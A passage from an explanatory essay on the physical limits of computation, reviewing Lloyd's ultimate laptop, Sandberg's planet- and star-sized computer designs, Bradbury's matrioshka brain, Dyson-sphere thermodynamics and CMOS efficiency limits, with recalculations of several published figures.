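Lloyd hedged these results heavily. He wrote of the memory limit that "packaging issues alone make it unlikely that this limit can be obtained", even leaving aside stability and control. He thought the black-hole computer might be impossible to build, and he left open whether computation is possible under such extreme conditions. He was more hopeful about partial progress in memory, where storing one bit per atom breaks no physical law.

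Lloyd's preprint is less consistent about whether the limits can be reached. After working out what correcting errors at full speed would require, he called the technical problems "probably insuperable". A few pages later he concluded that it is "not impossible that they [the limits] may ultimately be reached".

At the end of the published paper, Lloyd wrote that if, "as seems highly unlikely", Moore's law could continue, it would take only 250 years to close the gap of 40 orders of magnitude between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop. This is the sentence in the paper most likely to be mistaken for a forecast. Anyone who quotes the 250 years without the qualification attributes to Lloyd a projection he never made.

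The arithmetic is also imprecise. Forty orders of magnitude is 40/log₁₀ 2, or about 133 doublings, which would take 200 years at the published paper's doubling time of 18 months and 266 years at the preprint's two years. Lloyd writes 250 years in both versions, so he probably rounded down from the two-year figure and did not update it when he changed the doubling time. The published paper also compares 10^10 operations per second with 10^51, which is 41 orders of magnitude and adds five to seven years. These discrepancies do not affect the physics, but even without the warning, a date that shifts by decades with a small change in the assumed growth rate would be weak evidence.

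Lloyd was less careful in the Edge talk, where he said that the questions of how powerful computers can be and where Moore's law must stop "turn out to be exactly the same". They are the same only if engineers keep improving computers until every particle and joule in them is used for computation, and the derivation does not imply that they will.

### Whether the speed limit is a true ceiling

The Margolus–Levitin theorem follows from standard quantum mechanics. To derive a limit on every possible one-kilogram computer from it, Lloyd had to assume how much energy the computer can use and what counts as an operation.

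The assumption about energy is safe, though it makes the ceiling looser for ordinary materials. The theorem uses energy above the ground state, and the figure of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second comes from taking empty space as the ground state, so that all of *mc*² counts. Physicists have never seen protons and neutrons disappear except by annihilating with antimatter. If they never disappear on their own, and gravity plays no part, the lowest-energy form of a kilogram of atoms is close to a lump of iron, which still has nearly all of its mass. A kilogram of hydrogen would then have only about 0.9% of *mc*² to compute with, and its limit would be around 5 × 10^48 operations per second. Lloyd avoided this restriction by noting that matter can collapse into a black hole and evaporate, which does not preserve the number of protons and neutrons. A computer made half of antimatter would also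 avoid it.

The limit also depends on quantum mechanics being correct. Valentini (2002) discusses a hypothetical kind of matter that does not follow the usual quantum probabilities and might survive as relic particles from the early universe. Such matter could violate the uncertainty principle and carry instantaneous signals. It could also be used to efficiently solve NP-complete problems, a large class of search problems for which no fast general method is known. This would undermine both Bremermann's argument about search and Lloyd's figure for speed. There is no evidence that such matter exists, so Valentini's proposal gives little reason to expect that the limit can be exceeded.

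The definition of an operation is a more serious problem, because the objection to it requires no new physics. Lloyd wrote in the preprint that the maximum speed depends on successive states of the computer being distinguishable. Stephen Jordan challenged this in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017). He described model quantum computers whose clock speed becomes arbitrarily large relative to both their average energy and their spread in energy as the number of steps in the computation increases. These machines obey the Margolus–Levitin theorem but are not bound by Lloyd's limit, because one step of the computation does not have to take the machine all the way to a distinguishable state.

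A simplified model shows how this can work. A particle moves along a row of sites, and the machine carries out one step of the program each time the particle moves forward one site. In quantum mechanics the particle can start spread out over many sites, say *w*. Moving the whole pattern forward by one site then hardly changes the state, and the machine reaches a distinguishable state only when the pattern has moved by about its own width. By the theorem, that larger change takes at least *h*/4*E*, but the program advances by roughly *w* steps in that time. The user reads the answer after the whole pattern has passed the final site, so the end of the calculation has to be distinguishable from the beginning, but neighbouring steps don't have to be distinguishable from each other.

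In this model, running the program *w* times faster at fixed energy requires the coupling between neighbouring sites to grow roughly as *w*². The theorem does not limit the strength of such couplings, although real materials do. Jordan similarly concluded that energy alone does not limit the speed of computation, and that a bound needs further physical assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for signals. Nikolai Sinitsyn reached a similar result by a different argument in *Is there a quantum limit on speed of computation?* (2018). He argued that a computer with access to quantum memory could in principle perform each elementary step with arbitrarily little energy and time.

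Lloyd's figure therefore limits how often a kilogram of matter can pass from one distinguishable state to another. It limits computation only for machines that make such a change at every step, as ordinary digital computers do. Anyone who claims that no future machine could exceed 5 × 10^50 steps per second needs to justify considering only such machines. That isn't necessary for someone who cites the figure only to show that physics leaves much room above present computers, but they still have to explain why any of that room is usable.

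For computers made of atoms, the restriction probably makes no practical difference. If neighbouring atoms are 10^-10 metres apart, and each can take part in at most one step in the time light takes to travel between them, then each atom is limited to about 3 × 10^18 steps per second, and the 10^25 atoms in a kilogram to about 3 × 10^43. This rough bound is ten million times lower than Lloyd's, and Jordan's objection does not affect it because it does not use the Margolus–Levitin theorem. Jordan's result makes a difference for matter far denser than atoms, where physicists know much less about how closely information can be packed and how strongly the parts of a machine can interact.

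## Planet-sized and star-sized computers

Lloyd could derive his figure without describing a working machine, but most of the well-known figures for much larger computers come from descriptions of machines. Anders Sandberg sketched a planet-sized computer, or *Jupiter brain*, and another spread through a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. Robert Bradbury proposed the *matrioshka brain*, a set of nested Dyson spheres in which each runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Both men drew on K. Eric Drexler's designs for molecular computers. Most of their figures are therefore design estimates, only as reliable as the designs and the arithmetic. Several of Sandberg's printed numbers are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

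### Exploratory engineering and Drexler's nanocomputer

Such design estimates come from exploratory engineering, which only has to show that at least a given amount of computing power is possible. The engineer can therefore choose whichever mechanism is easiest to analyse, even if it isn't the best, and the estimate will still hold if someone later thinks of a better machine.

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) quotes a 1966 passage in which the physicist Freeman Dyson offered "an existence proof for certain technological possibilities", based on "crude and clumsy methods" for jobs such as taking planets apart. Dyson declined to discuss why anyone would want to do such things. He reasoned that if a project is physically possible, one technological society in a million may feel driven to attempt it. That may be enough for an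 astronomer looking for signs of aliens, but it gives no reason to expect any particular society, including ours, to attempt the project.

Drexler applied the method to a mechanical computer in *Nanosystems* (1992). Rods about a nanometre wide slide past one another, and a knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it move. This interlock does the job of a transistor. Drexler expected electronic devices to be faster, but the friction and thermal vibration of rods were easier to calculate. He estimated that a processor with a million such interlocks would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, carry out about a billion instructions per second and draw about 60 nanowatts. That is 6 × 10^-17 joules per instruction, or a little over 10^16 instructions per joule. A cubic centimetre containing 10^12 such processors would carry out about 10^21 instructions per second on somewhat less than 10^5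 watts.

Each instruction would still use about 20,000 times the Landauer limit's energy at room temperature. As with Nvidia's B200 chip, this ratio overstates the room for improvement. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, which is a rough equivalence, the design would be about 2,000 times as efficient as the B200 at 16-bit precision.

Nobody has built a computer of this kind, so the estimate depends on the analysis alone. In his paper on matrioshka brains, Bradbury (1999) cited a 1998 judgement that no serious challenge to Drexler's ideas had appeared in a decade. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), however, the US National Research Council accepted that theorists can do such calculations but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that molecular manufacturing would eventually reach. I think 10^16 instructions per joule is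 a reasonable design estimate, though a safety margin protects only against problems the designer anticipated.

### The limits Sandberg started from

*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reviews the density, speed, size, heat and signal-delay limits on very large computers, then sketches three examples.

Sandberg based his estimate of storage density on Drexler's figure of about ten atoms per bit, which he converted to 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. White dwarf matter might hold 10^29 if each nucleus could store a bit. For nuclear matter, which makes up neutron stars, he gave an upper bound of 10^40. That figure seems too high, because the paper gives the density of a neutron star as 10^17 grams per cubic centimetre, and the usual value is closer to 10^17 kilograms per cubic metre, which is a thousand times less. At the lower density, one bit per particle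 would allow roughly 10^38 bits per cubic centimetre. Sandberg said that nobody knows whether nuclear matter can form the stable structures that a memory needs.

Energy limits how fast a computer can switch. A switch that flips 10^15 times per second needs about *h* × 10^15 joules, where *h* is Planck's constant in joule-seconds. That is 7 × 10^-19 joules, about the strength of a chemical bond, so a molecular computer that switched faster would start to break its own bonds. Nuclear reactions take about 4 × 10^-24 seconds, so a computer made of nuclear matter could in principle switch hundreds of millions of times faster.

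Gravity limits the size of a solid computer. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere grows with the square of its radius. Sandberg estimated that carbon bonds fail at about 1.6 × 10^11 pascals. The centre of a solid diamond sphere reaches that pressure at a radius of 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the material's density doubles the largest possible radius and allows four times the mass, but signals have further to travel.

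Heat is a tighter constraint, because a sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If each cubic metre gives off *P* watts and the material can tolerate a temperature *T*, the largest possible radius is 3σ*T*⁴/*P*, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates. At 1,000 kelvin and one watt per cubic metre, the limit is 170 kilometres. Brain tissue gives off about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, and a solid ball producing heat at that rate could have a radius of only 12 metres at the same temperature. Separate radiators or reversible computing would allow a larger machine, although Sandberg noted that a reversible machine still has to dissipate energy to correct errors and deal with an unpredictable environment.

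Sandberg defined a ratio for delay, *S*, as the time a signal takes to cross the machine divided by the time one component takes to switch. It is around 1 for a human brain and below 0.01 for the processors of 1999. A larger *S* means each component goes through more steps before a signal from across the machine reaches it.

The speed of light limits how fast any machine can communicate, whereas ten atoms per bit is Drexler's design estimate, and a better design might use fewer.

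### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

*Zeus*, Sandberg's planet-sized computer, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Fusion reactors outside it supply the power. Its processing nodes switch once per picosecond (10^-12 seconds). Each node is 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in that time, so every node has *S* = 1.

Most of Zeus is wiring. Sandberg gave each node 100 links and assumed that 1% of them run to distant parts of the sphere. The number of nodes grows with the cube of the radius, and the long links also get longer, so the total volume of the long links grows with the fourth power. At a radius of 9,000 kilometres, the links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Sandberg therefore put the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, like the cortex of a brain, and filled the interior with connections.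 He guessed that a link would be a tenth of a micrometre across. If it were one micrometre, the layer would shrink to about 14 metres and Zeus would have a hundredth as many nodes.

The layer has a volume of 4π × (9 × 10^6)² × 1,350, or 1.4 × 10^18 cubic metres. Each node takes up 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres, so there is room for 5 × 10^28 nodes. The paper gives 5 × 10^37, which is a billion times too large. A cubic metre contains a billion cubic millimetres, so Sandberg may have mixed up his units. At one operation per picosecond for each node, Zeus performs 5 × 10^40 operations per second, not the 10^49 given in the paper.

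The same error made Zeus look harder to run. Sending a bit takes roughly *k* times the link's noise temperature in energy, and the paper divides a budget of 10^10 watts among 2.5 × 10^39 links. Sandberg calculated that for each link to carry a million bits per second, the noise temperature would have to be below about 10^-13 kelvin. With the corrected number of links, the limit is about 3 × 10^-4 kelvin. That is still far below the machine's working temperature of 4 kelvin, so Zeus would have to recycle most of its signalling energy, as Sandberg expected.

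Sandberg also pointed out that a node has room for many processors, so his count of operations could be up to 10^12 times too low. Whether Zeus could use the extra processors depends on how much heat it can shed. At 4 kelvin, its surface can radiate only 10^10 watts, enough for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second. Even at the corrected speed, Zeus could erase a bit in only one of every 200 million operations.

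The problem looks worse with a figure from Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* In that post, quantum-dot logic, the technology he chose for Zeus, gives off about 62,000 watts of heat per cubic metre. A layer of 1.4 × 10^18 cubic metres would then give off 8 × 10^22 watts, and the sphere's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it all. Under the post's rule for slowing such logic down, cutting its power a thousandfold makes it about 30 times slower. If the rule holds over such a wide range, the nodes would have to run about three million times slower to stay at 4 kelvin.

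*Uranos* is a Dyson sphere of independently orbiting structures at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It uses the 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of material in the solar system outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium. Sandberg gave it the same kind of nodes as Zeus. At the density of diamond, one node weighs about 10^-7 kilograms, so the material is enough for about 2 × 10^33 nodes, not the printed 10^39. This correction lowers the speed from 10^51 to about 2 × 10^45 operations per second. At that speed, the machine can erase several bits for every operation, so it doesn't need reversible computing and is more plausible in that respect.

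Sandberg also asked which Dyson sphere would erase the most bits. A larger sphere is colder, so each erasure takes less energy, but in his model it also extracts less useful energy. The best was a shell at 6 kelvin, 6.8 × 10^14 metres (629 light-hours) from the Sun, which he called "obviously far too large to be practical". He wrote that it could erase 1.2 × 10^50 bits per second. However, half of the Sun's 4 × 10^26 watts, used at 6 kelvin, is enough for only 3.5 × 10^48 erasures per second. Even the Sun's whole output, used at 3 kelvin, would allow only 1.4 × 10^49. The forum post *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* independently calculates nearly the same maximum, 1.47 × 10^49. Its author later added that this is too low to be a limit on computation, since computers can in principle avoid the Landauer limit.

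The recalculated values in this table follow from Sandberg's own inputs and do not appear in his paper.

| Quantity | Printed value | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus: nodes | 5 × 10^37 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Zeus: operations per second | 10^49 | 5 × 10^40 |
| Uranos: nodes | 10^39 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Uranos: operations per second | 10^51 | 2 × 10^45 |
| Uranos: power at 30% efficiency (W) | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
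| Uranos: erasures per second | 7.9 × 10^45 | 3 × 10^46 |
| Erasures by Uranos for each one by Zeus | 10^22 | 10^14 |
| Best solar shell: erasures per second | 1.2 × 10^50 | 3.5 × 10^48 |

*Chronos*, the third machine, has a more serious problem, because an object with its mass and size would be a black hole. Sandberg described it as a ball of quark matter, made by collapsing a cluster of stars, with a mass of 5 × 10^35 kilograms and a radius of 100 kilometres, and credited it with 10^85 operations per second. But by the formula in his own paper, the Schwarzschild radius for that mass is about 740,000 kilometres, thousands of times the radius he gave Chronos.

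Sandberg hoped that rotation would keep Chronos from collapsing. In general relativity, a spinning body has no horizon only if its angular momentum divided by *Mc* exceeds *GM*/*c*², which here is 370,000 kilometres. Since no part can move faster than light, that ratio can reach only about 100 kilometres for a body 100 kilometres in radius. Chronos would therefore have a horizon, so it is not a design estimate. Its speed, about 4% of Lloyd's ceiling for the same mass, comes from assuming that every particle switches as fast as nuclear physics allows.

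Sandberg didn't present these machines as forecasts. He called the paper a preliminary review and wrote that whether they can be built is "of course unknown", although many of them "appear within the reach of an advanced technological civilization". He left out software and the difficulty of the problems to be solved, which he suggested might be harder barriers than physics. He was more cautious in the later post, concluding that "building a Jupiter-sized computer is tough" and that asteroid-sized ones would be far easier. He thought a planet-sized one would have to compute reversibly or serve mostly as storage.

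### Where Bradbury's 10^42 comes from

Bradbury estimated that a matrioshka brain could perform about 10^42 operations per second, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later used in arguments about simulations and future lives. The estimate probably comes from multiplying the Sun's output of 4 × 10^26 watts by Drexler's efficiency of 10^16 instructions per joule, which gives 4 × 10^42 instructions per second.

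A comparison from the summer of 1999 fits this explanation. Bradbury (1999) claimed in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that a matrioshka brain would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thought capacity of the whole human population. With six billion people, 10^42 operations per second then implies 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 per human brain, which is near or slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range.

The figure depends on the available power and hardly at all on the amount of matter. At 10^21 instructions per second for each cubic centimetre, the processors would fill a cube only 160 kilometres wide, with about the mass of a modest asteroid. Nearly everything else in the machine would collect sunlight, carry signals or remove heat.

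The estimated speed of a star-powered computer therefore depends on the assumed efficiency. *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017) puts the speed at 9 × 10^18 times that of the fastest supercomputer of the day, or about 10^36 floating-point operations per second. That is a millionth of Bradbury's figure and implies roughly the efficiency of supercomputers in 2017. The table gives the speeds for the same 4 × 10^26 watts at five efficiencies.

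| Assumed efficiency | Per joule | Total per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Eddison and colleagues | 3 × 10^9 floating-point operations | 10^36 |
| Nvidia B200, 16-bit peak | 4.5 × 10^12 floating-point operations | 2 × 10^39 |
| Drexler's nanocomputer | 10^16 instructions | 4 × 10^42 |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 3.5 × 10^20 erasures | 1.4 × 10^47 |
| Landauer limit at 3 K | 3.5 × 10^22 erasures | 1.4 × 10^49 |

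The totals are not strictly comparable because the units differ between rows. Even so, the totals for one star differ by 13 orders of magnitude, so anyone who quotes a figure for a matrioshka brain should say which efficiency it assumes.

As a design estimate, 10^42 is fairly modest, since it is based on a worked-out machine and is far below the Landauer limit. But Bradbury also predicted, in the abstract of his paper, that if expected progress in chip-making, economic growth, neuroscience and programming continues, these trends will converge on machines that use a star's entire output. In a message of December 1999 he wrote that civilisations move "very quickly" from using a planet's energy to using a star's.

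Drexler's calculation does not support that claim, and the trends support it only weakly. Wright estimates that all the solar panels people have put into orbit cover about 0.1 square kilometres and block roughly 10^-19 of the Sun's light. Progress in chip-making is weak evidence about whether anyone will scale up construction by 19 orders of magnitude.

Bradbury told the same correspondent that the paper was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. In that message he also credited Bremermann and Bekenstein with the finding that erasing a bit takes energy. Later that day, in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, he corrected himself and named Landauer.

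### Whether nested shells help

Bradbury wrote that a single Dyson sphere full of computers might use about 30% of the Sun's energy, whereas nested spheres might use 80–90%. Wright found little or no advantage in nesting for computers that work at the Landauer limit.

Wright's argument is about entropy. A sphere in a steady state has to radiate all the energy it receives, so it can't use energy up. It can only receive the energy as hot starlight, which carries little entropy, and send it out as cooler radiation, which carries more. Each erased bit adds *k* ln 2 of entropy, so the difference between what comes in and what goes out limits the number of erasures. For a star with luminosity *L* and surface temperature *T*\*, and a sphere at temperature *T*, the maximum rate is

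*r* = (4*L* / 3*k* ln 2) × (1/*T* − 1/*T*\*).

The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries more entropy per unit of energy than ordinary heat flow. A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance would have a temperature of about 394 kelvin, so it could erase at most 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second.

If a hotter sphere at temperature *T*₁ is added inside it, the inner sphere's rate is proportional to 1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*\*. The outer sphere now receives radiation at *T*₁, so its rate is proportional to 1/*T* − 1/*T*₁. When the two rates are added, *T*₁ cancels, and the total is the same as for the outer sphere alone. The temperatures of any further spheres cancel in the same way.

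This result assumes that no sphere sends radiation back inwards. Wright justifies this with optical circulators, which send light entering from one side out by a different path. Following Dyson, he treats them as an existence proof and doesn't claim that anyone could build them on this scale.

Nesting can help computers that work far above the Landauer limit, such as Drexler's. If an operation uses a fixed amount of energy at any temperature, the number of operations depends on the work that the spheres extract. By Wright's formula, each sphere can extract at most *L*(1 − *T*/*T*\*). One sphere at 394 kelvin can extract 93% of the Sun's output. If it surrounds another at about 1,500 kelvin, each can extract 74% of the energy passing through it, for a total of 148%, which exceeds 100% because the outer sphere reuses heat from the inner one. With the outermost temperature fixed, any number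 of ideal spheres would extract less than three times the work of one, so Bradbury's ratio of about three is near the ideal maximum. His 30% for a single sphere is also well below what Wright's physics allows, and a better collector would remove most of the need for nesting.

Wright also finds that a different shape, a very small, hot sphere, is generally the best use of scarce material, because the same mass covers more of the star from close up. For a thin covering, his formula gives the most computation per kilogram at 1.8 times the star's radius. Around the Sun, a sphere of that size would be at about 4,300 kelvin, far too hot for a molecular computer.

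### Signal delay and modular minds

Communication delays have led some people to doubt that very large computers are worth building, even with enough power and cooling. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to travel between typical points on the surface of Zeus, enough time for each node to perform 40 billion operations. In Uranos the average delay is 11 minutes, or more than 600 trillion operations. If every step had to wait for an answer from the far side, nearly all of the machine would sit idle. According to Sandberg's later post, a computer with a nanosecond cycle can be only centimetres across if the delay is to stay comparable to the processing time, and a planet-sized one would have to slow down to about 25 cycles per second.

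Bradbury accepted part of this objection. He said that making a matrioshka brain larger brings diminishing returns, and that a compact machine might solve some problems sooner. He still preferred the larger structure because a compact one is harder to cool. He estimated that a solid planet-sized computer would use more than 99.999% of its power to pump coolant.

Sandberg replied that a mind does not need all its parts to be synchronized. In humans, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems intervene only when necessary. The brain as a whole acts on a scale of hundreds of milliseconds, yet people experience themselves as unified and able to react quickly. Sandberg conjectured that a larger mind could have more such levels, with the highest running very slowly. He estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could spread over 30,000 kilometres,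 more than the width of Zeus, before delays began to limit it.

How much the objection matters depends on what the computer is for. Tasks that split into independent parts, such as running billions of separate minds, need few long-distance signals because each part can occupy a small region. A single mind that draws on the whole machine for each thought would need many. Sandberg's evidence that such a mind could stay unified comes from the human brain, where *S* is around 1. For Zeus, *S* is about 4 × 10^10, and nobody knows whether a hierarchy that works for the brain would produce one mind at that scale or a society of many.

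## How heat, errors and materials lower the figure

One kilogram of AI hardware in 2026 performs a few times 10^16 simple arithmetic operations per second, about 34 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's ceiling. Part of that gap comes from the behaviour of heat and atoms, and better engineering will not remove that part. The rest comes from how manufacturers currently build chips. Lloyd's own paper contains the first two deductions from the ceiling.

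### Errors in the ultimate laptop

Even a reversible computer will make occasional mistakes. To correct one, it has to push the wrong bit out into the environment, which costs at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. Lloyd worked out how many mistakes the ultimate laptop could afford. He assumed that it gets rid of wrong bits as thermal radiation at the temperature of its memory, 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. A one-litre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres, so by the Stefan–Boltzmann law it radiates

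5.67 × 10^-8 × (5.87 × 10^8)⁴ × 0.06 = 4.04 × 10^26 watts,

slightly more than the Sun's output. At that temperature *kT* ln 2 is 5.6 × 10^-15 joules, so the radiation can carry away 7.2 × 10^40 bits per second. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so no more than about one in 7.5 billion can go wrong, an error rate of 1.3 × 10^-10. (Lloyd prints a rate per square metre that is six times too high, apparently because he had already counted the cube's six faces. His total is right.)

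Energy also has to enter the machine as fast as it leaves. At this rate, the laptop's entire mass-energy would last about 0.2 nanoseconds, so the operators would have to supply 4.5 million tonnes of fuel per second and convert all of it to energy. Lloyd concluded that the heat from correcting errors is a reason to run the machine below its maximum speed.

Any computer that makes ε errors per operation and can shed *P* watts of heat at temperature *T* is limited to *P*/(ε*kT* ln 2) operations per second, even if correcting errors is its only source of heat. One processor in a 2026 AI data centre gets roughly 2,500 watts of cooling. At 300 kelvin, with one error in 10^10 operations, that much cooling would limit a machine to about 9 × 10^33 operations per second. To run at Lloyd's ceiling on the same cooling, it could make only one error in 6 × 10^26 operations. Nobody knows whether matter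 at half a billion degrees could compute that reliably, or at all.

### Ordinary matter at 10^40 operations per second

Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram that stays ordinary matter, 10^40 operations per second, avoids the extreme temperature. Heat is still a severe problem.

If every operation erased one bit at 300 kelvin, the kilogram would release 10^40 × 2.9 × 10^-21, or about 3 × 10^19 watts. This is more than 160 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Radiating this heat at 300 kelvin would take a surface about 120 times as large as the Earth's. Without such a radiator the machine would heat up, and each erasure would then release more heat, because *kT* ln 2 rises with temperature. A bare one-litre cube would radiate heat as fast as it produced it only at about 3 × 10^8 kelvin, where it would no longer be ordinary matter.

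The figure of 10^40 operations per second therefore makes sense only for a computer that hardly ever erases anything. A one-litre cube at 1,000 kelvin radiates about 3,400 watts, enough for 3.6 × 10^23 erasures per second. It could erase one bit for every 3 × 10^16 operations, including the erasures needed to correct errors. Sandberg's planet-sized Zeus could erase one bit for every 200 million operations. A thousandfold improvement in the cube's cooling would close only three of the sixteen orders of magnitude between its erasure rate and its operation rate.

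### Loose limits and tight ones

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, divided the known limits into loose ones, which are far from anything a machine approaches, and tight ones, which are close to practice. He judged results like Lloyd's "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". Though sceptical of Lloyd's paper, he treated its aside about 250 years as a forecast, writing that Lloyd gives Moore's law 150 years. In the semiconductor industry's roadmap at the time, the figure was 10 to 20 years.

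In Markov's account, wires and heat held chips back. Thinner wires have more electrical resistance, while taller or wider ones interact more with their neighbours, and both effects slow signals. He reported that 50–80% of the gates in high-performance chips only boosted signals along long wires. Power had become a constraint about a decade earlier. Until then, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so designers could fit more of them onto a chip of the same size without making it hotter. When that stopped, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, and designers began to leave parts of each chip switched off.

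Engineering limits are tighter than Lloyd's, but engineers sometimes get round them. The usual diffraction formula gives about 69 nanometres as the smallest feature that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can print. Manufacturers nevertheless used this light for their 14-nanometre generation of chips, partly by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right. Predictions have also been too optimistic. The industry consensus was that processors would run at 10 gigahertz in a generation that reached only 3 to 4.

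Markov considered one general limit reasonably tight. Fisher published it in 1988. In *t* steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to *t*. In three dimensions, there are about *t*³ such processors, and each performs *t* steps, so at most about *t*⁴ operations can contribute to an answer. A calculation that needs *N* operations therefore takes at least about *N*^(1/4) steps, however many processors are available. For 10^40 operations, that is about 10^10 steps. On a flat chip, where the exponent is 1/3, it is about 2 × 10^13. The argument ignores constant factors, but it shows why the total number of operations per second may be a poor guide to how soon a particular answer arrives.

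### How efficient conventional chips can become

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present technology can go. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all current processors. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = *QN* + *CLNV*².

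They took the same range for the number of transistors and the number of wires, *N*, and assigned these values to the inputs.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| *N*, switches (or wires charged) per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| *C*, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| *L*, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
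| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest value of *Q* is about ten times the Landauer limit because a switch must also be reliable. The chance that thermal noise carries a bit over an energy barrier *E* falls roughly as exp(−*E*/*kT*), so a barrier of *kT* ln 2 would let through half of all attempts. Reducing the chance to 10^-10 takes a barrier of 23*kT*, and reducing it to 10^-20 takes 46*kT*, or 66 times the Landauer limit.

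For *N*, Ho and colleagues started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation. Their upper value allows for control circuits and other overheads, which are large in real chips. The H100, a 2022 AI chip, has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that is about ten times what a bare multiplier needs.

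Materials determine the other inputs. The capacitance of wires has hardly changed in one or two decades, and better insulators can lower it only about fourfold before designers must space the wires further apart. Each transistor on the H100 takes up an area about 100 nanometres wide. Ho and colleagues thought future transistors might be as narrow as 2.5 nanometres, only a few atoms across, which would also shorten the wires.

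Ho and colleagues' input ranges would allow between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule if only switching used energy, and between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 if only the wires did. The paper prints a narrower range for the wires, but a later passage uses 10^19 as the upper end. They drew values at random from all the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the equivalent for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, which is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. They gave a 50% chance that progress would stop by that point.

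This estimate is much more useful than Lloyd's ceiling for judging a forecast about ordinary chips, but it is less certain. The ranges are partly guesses, and Ho and colleagues described their treatment of correlations between the inputs as ad hoc. Their model also includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as roughly 500 operations on it. Chips have to reuse each number many times to spread this energy over more operations, and tasks that don't allow such reuse will stay further from the limit.

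A different technology could exceed the limit, since the paper's definition of CMOS excludes optical connections, carbon nanotubes, reversible circuits and designs that merge memory with logic. Drexler's mechanical nanocomputer would perform 10^16 instructions per joule, about twice the central estimate for 4-bit operations, and an instruction usually does more than a 4-bit operation.

### Heat beyond the Landauer limit

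Even an ideal device produces heat that the Landauer limit omits. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call the limit "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". It assumes that a designer can use any physical process, including an infinitely slow one. Real computers have to finish on time, follow a clock and consist of separate parts. Each constraint causes *entropy production*, which is unrecoverable heat above the Landauer limit.

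Small examples show how large the extra costs are:

- *Speed.* When a device erases a random bit, the bit jumps at random between 0 and 1 on its way to 0. If it makes *A* jumps on average, the extra heat is at least *kT*/2*A*. With a single jump this adds 72% to the Landauer limit, and with a hundred jumps less than 1%. A slower erasure leaves time for more jumps.
- *Mismatched inputs.* Suppose that an eraser works ideally on bits that are equally often 0 and 1, but receives bits that are 0 in 99% of cases. Such a bit contains only 0.08 bits of information, so the minimum heat is 8% of *kT* ln 2. The eraser still releases the full *kT* ln 2, twelve times the minimum.
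- *Separate parts.* If two bits always have the same value, they contain one bit of information between them. Two erasers that handle them separately release 2*kT* ln 2, twice what is necessary.

A clock makes mismatch unavoidable, because the chip repeats the same physical process in every cycle while the statistics of its data change.

*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* describes a trade-off between speed and heat. To test whether *n* random bits are all 1, a circuit can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This is fast, but its entropy production grows in proportion to *n*. A chain that takes in one bit at a time is slow, but its entropy production stays below a constant however long the chain gets, because the running answer is soon almost certain to be 0, which leaves little uncertainty for the later gates to deal with.

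*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* also corrects a common reading of the Landauer limit, that the energy used to erase a bit is always lost. In its example, a particle in a cylinder represents 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half. Pushing a piston slowly down to the middle erases the bit and releases *kT* ln 2 of heat, but letting the piston rise slowly returns all the work, so only the excess work from pushing too fast is lost for good.

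Present chips use tens of millions of times the Landauer limit per operation, and these theorems explain very little of that excess. In the small examples, the unavoidable extra energy is about equal to the limit itself. Wolpert and colleagues note that ribosomes, the molecular machines that translate genes into proteins, by contrast work within about a factor of ten of the limit. Physicists may yet prove stronger bounds for whole computers, but for now most of the gap seems to come from how chips are engineered.

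### The efficiency of a 2026 AI chip

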